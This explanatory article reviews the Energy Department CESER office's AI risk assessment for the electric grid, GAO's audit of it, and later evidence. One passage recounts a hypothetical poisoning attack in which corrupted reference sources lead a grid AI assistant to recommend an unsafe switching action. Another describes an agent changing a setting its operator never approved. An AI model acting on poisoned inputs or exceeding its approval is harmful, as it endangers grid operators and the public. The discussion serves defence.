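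The office has less money for this work than when it wrote the report. Its budget was $200 million in both 2024 and 2025. The Trump administration asked for $150 million for 2026, a 25 percent cut, but Congress provided $190 million. For 2027 the administration asked for $160.2 million, 16 percent less than Congress provided for 2026. The number of staff CESER funds fell from 73 in 2025 to 67 in 2026, and the 2027 request would keep it at 67.

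These totals cover everything CESER does, including its response to hurricanes and wildfires. The budget requests don't list AI-FORTS separately. For 2027, it would share $27 million for technology development with work on severe weather, physical attacks and electromagnetic pulses.

AI takes priority within the smaller budget. CESER had already announced the move from traditional cybersecurity research towards AI in its 2026 request, in nearly the same words, although MeriTalk presented it as a change in the 2027 request. The 2027 request would cut funding for the work that CESER used to fund as risk management tools and technologies by 23 percent, from $109.5 million to $84 million.

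That trade is questionable because much of the protection CESER recommended against AI risks is ordinary cybersecurity, such as controlling who can alter important data and checking suppliers' software. If AI research displaces research on those basics, a utility could end up running a well-tested model on a computer that is poorly protected.

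## How well did the report assess the risks?

In December 2024, GAO published an audit of all 17 AI risk assessments that the sector agencies had sent to Homeland Security, covering the 16 critical infrastructure sectors and one subsector. The agencies did well at listing uses of AI and ways to reduce risks. But none measured how large the risks were, which is a main purpose of a risk assessment.

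### The six tests

GAO drew six tests from existing federal guidance and checked them with experts, including some at the Department of Homeland Security. An assessment fully passed a test if it covered every element, and partially passed if it covered at least one but not all.

| Test | Results for the 17 assessments |
|---|---|
| Document the method, including scope, sources and assumptions | 15 fully, 2 partially |
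| Identify the uses of AI in the sector | 17 fully |
| Identify the risks, including threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | 16 partially, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | None fully |
| Identify mitigations | 16 fully, 1 not at all |
| Match mitigations to risks | 7 partially, 10 not at all |

The level of risk combines how likely an event is with how much harm it would do. Most agencies described the harm, but only one estimated likelihoods. Agencies that had thought about solutions also had trouble with the sixth test. One assessment mentioned "multiple strategies" for keeping networks reliable without saying what they were.

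GAO didn't name the sectors when it reported on the 17 assessments, so only the findings that hold for all 17 definitely apply to energy. CESER fully identified the sector's uses of AI. It did not fully identify the risks or fully match its mitigations to them, and it did not measure both the risks' likelihood and their harm. It probably documented its method fully, since 15 of the 17 assessments did.

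GAO reviewed the interim assessment, not the summary, but its findings help explain why the summary gives no probabilities. GAO found that CESER had not worked out the level of each risk, so CESER was not leaving the numbers out to save space or protect secrets. The Energy Department saw a draft of the audit and sent only technical comments.

### Why likelihood matters

Suppose, with invented figures, that a utility faces two risks. A forecasting failure would do $2 million of harm, and a backdoor in a model that helps run the grid would do $500 million. The expected cost of each risk is its harm multiplied by the chance of it happening in a given year. This is the average yearly loss over a very long time.

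| Risk | Chance per year | Harm | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting failure | 10% | $2 million | $200,000 |
| Backdoor, higher estimate | 0.1% | $500 million | $500,000 |
| Backdoor, lower estimate | 0.02% | $500 million | $100,000 |

The backdoor is a bigger problem than the forecasting failure if its chance is above 0.04 percent a year, or once in 2,500 years. The higher estimate is above that threshold and the lower one is below it. An assessment of harm alone would put the backdoor first at either estimate.

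The difference also affects which safeguards the utility should buy. One that costs $150,000 a year and completely removes the backdoor risk is a bargain at the higher estimate but loses money at the lower one. GAO connected the fourth test to the sixth because agencies that hadn't evaluated the level of risk had little basis for matching mitigations to it.

A utility could see from even a rough range that its decision depends on how likely the backdoor is, and so what it should try to find out. A precise figure would be false precision, because nobody can tell a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 5,000 for an attack that may never have happened. The forecasting failure is easier to estimate, because something that happens once a decade at one utility happens every year somewhere in the industry.

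The size of a single loss matters as well as the expected cost. A small utility could absorb a $2 million loss every ten years but be ruined by one $500 million loss, so it might reasonably pay more than $100,000 a year to avoid the backdoor. It would still want to know whether the chance was nearer to one in 1,000 or one in a million.

### The agencies' explanation

The agencies told GAO that 90 days was too short, that AI was changing quickly, and that they had little data on how companies used it or what had gone wrong. GAO partly blamed Homeland Security. Most agencies had followed its template, which didn't ask them to assess likelihood or the level of risk, or to match mitigations to risks.

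The incomplete template is the best of these excuses, but only a partial one, because NIST had published a general guide to assessing risks to federal information systems in 2012. GAO used that guide as one of the sources for its tests. Nearly all the agencies gave no likelihoods of any kind. Lack of data explains why they wouldn't give exact probabilities, but they could still have sorted risks into likely, possible and remote and explained their reasons.

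Homeland Security's revised template of August 2024 was better because it asked agencies to match mitigations to particular uses of AI and to use percentages or rankings. GAO found that it still didn't fully cover likelihood, and recommended that Homeland Security quickly fill the remaining gaps and share the new guidance with every sector agency. Homeland Security agreed and gave a completion date of March 31, 2025, two months after the second round of assessments was due. In February 2026 the recommendation was still open and the completion date had slipped by two years, according to GAO.

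The audit tested whether the agencies had followed a sound procedure, not whether their judgements were right. Some evidence is now available on whether three of CESER's judgements were right.

### Was autonomous control far off?

CESER thought autonomous control of critical systems unlikely in the near term. Published evidence supports that so far.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop in June 2024 with officials, researchers and companies from five sectors, including energy. To prepare, its researchers searched the Energy Department's summary and other sources for uses of AI. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reported no explicit example of generative AI, which produces text or other content, in operational technology. Companies used older kinds of AI there, but not widely, partly because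 they feared it would cause errors in critical equipment.

A year later, little seemed to have changed. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, judged that AI tools for the grid were promising but still at the pilot stage. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* cites a worldwide survey by the International Energy Agency in which 70 percent of grid operators reported using AI to manage and plan their assets, but only 23 percent used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand. For critical decisions, operators preferred software that gave advice. If fewer than a quarter use AI in daily operations, few probably let it run critical equipment alone. However, the survey results depend on what operators count as AI, and some may not count statistical forecasts they have used for decades.

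There are signs of movement in 2026. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026), in the trade magazine POWER, reports that the Energy Department's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, announced in September that it would use AI agents to "execute multi-step processes autonomously", according to Utility Dive. The utility declined to say which processes. The only use it described for its new agent software is financial forecasting, and its chief financial officer said that people would remain responsible for accountability and risk management. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the agents will operate the grid.

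Santee Cooper also illustrates how much damage AI can do without controlling anything. The utility plans to base its demand forecasts on a Google weather model that learns from data, rather than on traditional models based on physics. Its finance chief said that a one-degree error can shift demand by about 100 MW, and that running short of power in extreme weather could cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power. At that rate, 20 hours of emergency power would cost $2 million, the same as the harm in the invented example above. The new model may well be more accurate on average, but because it learns from past weather, it is exposed to the extrapolation problem in extreme weather, when mistakes are most expensive.

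### Was the electricity demand of AI an unintentional failure?

CESER put AI's own electricity use among the unintentional failures and called for more research on it. It was right to worry. Private forecasts of data-centre demand differ a great deal, but all of them show rapid growth:

- The investment bank Goldman Sachs expects US data centres to need 66 GW in 2027, up from 31 GW in 2025. Their share of the summer peak would rise from 4.1 to 8.5 percent.
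- EPRI, the power industry's research institute, estimates that they could use as much as 17 percent of US electricity by 2030.
- CSIS forecasts growth from 4 GW to 84 GW by 2030, and considers about 10 percent of US electricity within the decade a reasonable estimate.

The first two figures come from Utility Dive. CSIS's starting point of 4 GW is too far below Goldman Sachs's 31 GW for the two to be counting the same thing, so combining them into one trend would be a mistake.

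Requests for grid connections show the same pressure. According to Best Law Firms' *NYPSC Institutes Proceeding on Large-Load Interconnection Reform*, New York's grid operator had about 11.9 GW of large new loads in its queue by February 2026, more than 8.3 GW of which had joined in 2025. Not all of these loads are data centres, and developers may never build some of them.

CESER's category is harder to defend because the remedies come from grid planners and regulators rather than from testing models. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered system operators to provide transmission for large loads that can adjust their demand. This type of solution has little in common with the rest of the category.

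CESER's call for research has held up better. Boston University researchers found in a modelling study that AI workloads could vary their power use by 18 to 55 percent of the average and still serve users acceptably. A data centre that draws 100 MW on average might therefore free up 18 to 55 MW when the grid is short of power. EPRI is testing this at three sites. A modelled reduction is less useful to a grid operator than one it can rely on during a heat wave, and utilities and data-centre companies still disagree about who should control the reductions.

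A large load is harder to balance when it changes suddenly than when it is steady. Zografopoulos and colleagues list "large, dynamic" AI data-centre loads among the emerging challenges for grid security, but CESER's summary treats the problem mainly as strain from high consumption.

### Has AI helped attackers?

The evidence supports CESER's view that AI would help attackers, though it gives little indication of how much. In 2024, participants in the CSET workshop worried that AI would let less skilled attackers easily gather and combine information about a target. Generative AI had already improved targeted phishing, in which an attacker writes a convincing message to a particular person. Crichton and colleagues concluded that attackers found the technology useful for many tasks, but that it wasn't necessarily "game-changing".

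AI has improved a lot since then. A review from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes systems that can speed up reconnaissance, adapt an attack as it proceeds and coordinate its stages. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) identifies three main consequences for infrastructure: attacks cost less, more people can carry them out, and defenders have less time to respond.

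Having less time to detect an attack is the most awkward of these problems for utilities. Suppose an intruder once needed four days to get from an office computer to a control network. A security team that reviewed unusual activity every morning would have had several chances to notice. If AI cuts the time to four hours, the intruder can finish before the next review. The utility then has to detect and contain attacks automatically, which gives it another reason to hand decisions to AI.

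Thapa and colleagues reviewed existing research and did not measure attacks, so their review supports the direction of CESER's judgement but doesn't show how large the change in risk is. Defenders are using AI too. A utility still can't tell from this literature whether its yearly chance of a successful attack has risen by a tenth or tenfold, and GAO found the same gap in the assessments.

### What CESER covered only lightly

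CSET's researchers considered the summary relatively comprehensive about uses of AI. Their one complaint was that CESER hadn't specified whether the AI that might direct or assist control systems was generative or traditional. This matters because the two need different tests. A traditional forecasting model takes a fixed set of measurements and produces a number, which engineers can compare with what happened. But they can test only a small fraction of what a language model might receive or produce, because both its input and its output can be almost any text.

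CESER said little about AI agents, which was understandable in April 2024, when they were new. Its distinction between a human in the loop and a human on the loop works best for one decision at a time. If an operator asks an agent to find out why a sensor is giving strange readings, the agent might read the manual, query the controller, and then change a setting to see if the readings improve. The operator approved the task but not the change, so it is unclear whether the operator was in the loop or on it. To keep a human in the loop, the utility would have to decide in advance which steps need separate approval.

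Separate categories of risk also make it hard to see how one problem leads to another. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical transmission company whose AI assistant looks up manuals, incident records and notes on the layout of the grid. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, and during an emergency the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, which a tired operator accepts. Other software then reuses the same false information, which delays the recovery. In CESER's terms, this begins as a compromise of the supply chain or an adversarial attack, but the harm depends just as much on the operator and on connections between systems. A company that checked its protections one category at a time could miss how these problems combine. Limiting what the assistant can reach and making its actions easy to undo might do more good.

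The summary also pays little attention to the difference between large and small utilities, which CSET's workshop participants brought up repeatedly. Small providers have less money for AI and struggle to hire people who understand it. Their equipment is often old or custom-built and produces little digital data, and a model trained on another company's equipment may not work on theirs. They also have less say when industry groups write standards, so they may end up with best practices they can't afford to follow.

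Small utilities' limited resources weaken CESER's conclusion that companies can mitigate most AI risks by following good practice. A large utility can have specialists test a model before deployment, while a rural one may have to rely on the vendor's assurances. Crichton and colleagues suggest that products sold as a service could help small providers, who need AI to detect intruders as much as large ones do. That would probably improve their day-to-day security, but it would also make many of them dependent on the same few suppliers. The electricity industry's mutual assistance programme for cyber incidents could serve as a model for sharing expertise on AI.

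### New York's inventory

New York is now trying to collect some of the information that the federal agencies lacked. On September 17, 2026, the state's Public Service Commission launched an audit of how gas, water and electric utilities use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). The commission ordered each utility to file a complete inventory of its AI uses and disclose its policies for them. It will then compare those policies with common frameworks for governing AI.

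The commission already knew of some uses, including models that predict outages and software that analyses drone images of vegetation near power lines. But it said "the actual extent and scope" of AI in the state's utilities remained unclear, according to Utility Dive. The commission deals with these companies regularly and still lacked this information more than two years after CESER's report, which makes the federal agencies' complaint about missing data in early 2024 more believable.

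The commission has an advantage over CESER because it can order utilities to answer. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) reports that utilities must also state what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI, which CSET's researchers had found missing from the federal summary. Utilities must report twice a year, and the first filings were due within 60 days, in mid-November.

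The order demands information, so it isn't evidence that New York's utilities have managed AI badly. An inventory doesn't measure risk, but it is hard to estimate how often AI systems fail without knowing how many there are. The filings may also miss uses that a utility's managers don't know about. Thapa and colleagues warn about "shadow AI", which employees use without approval or records, for example when an engineer asks a public chatbot to help diagnose a fault.
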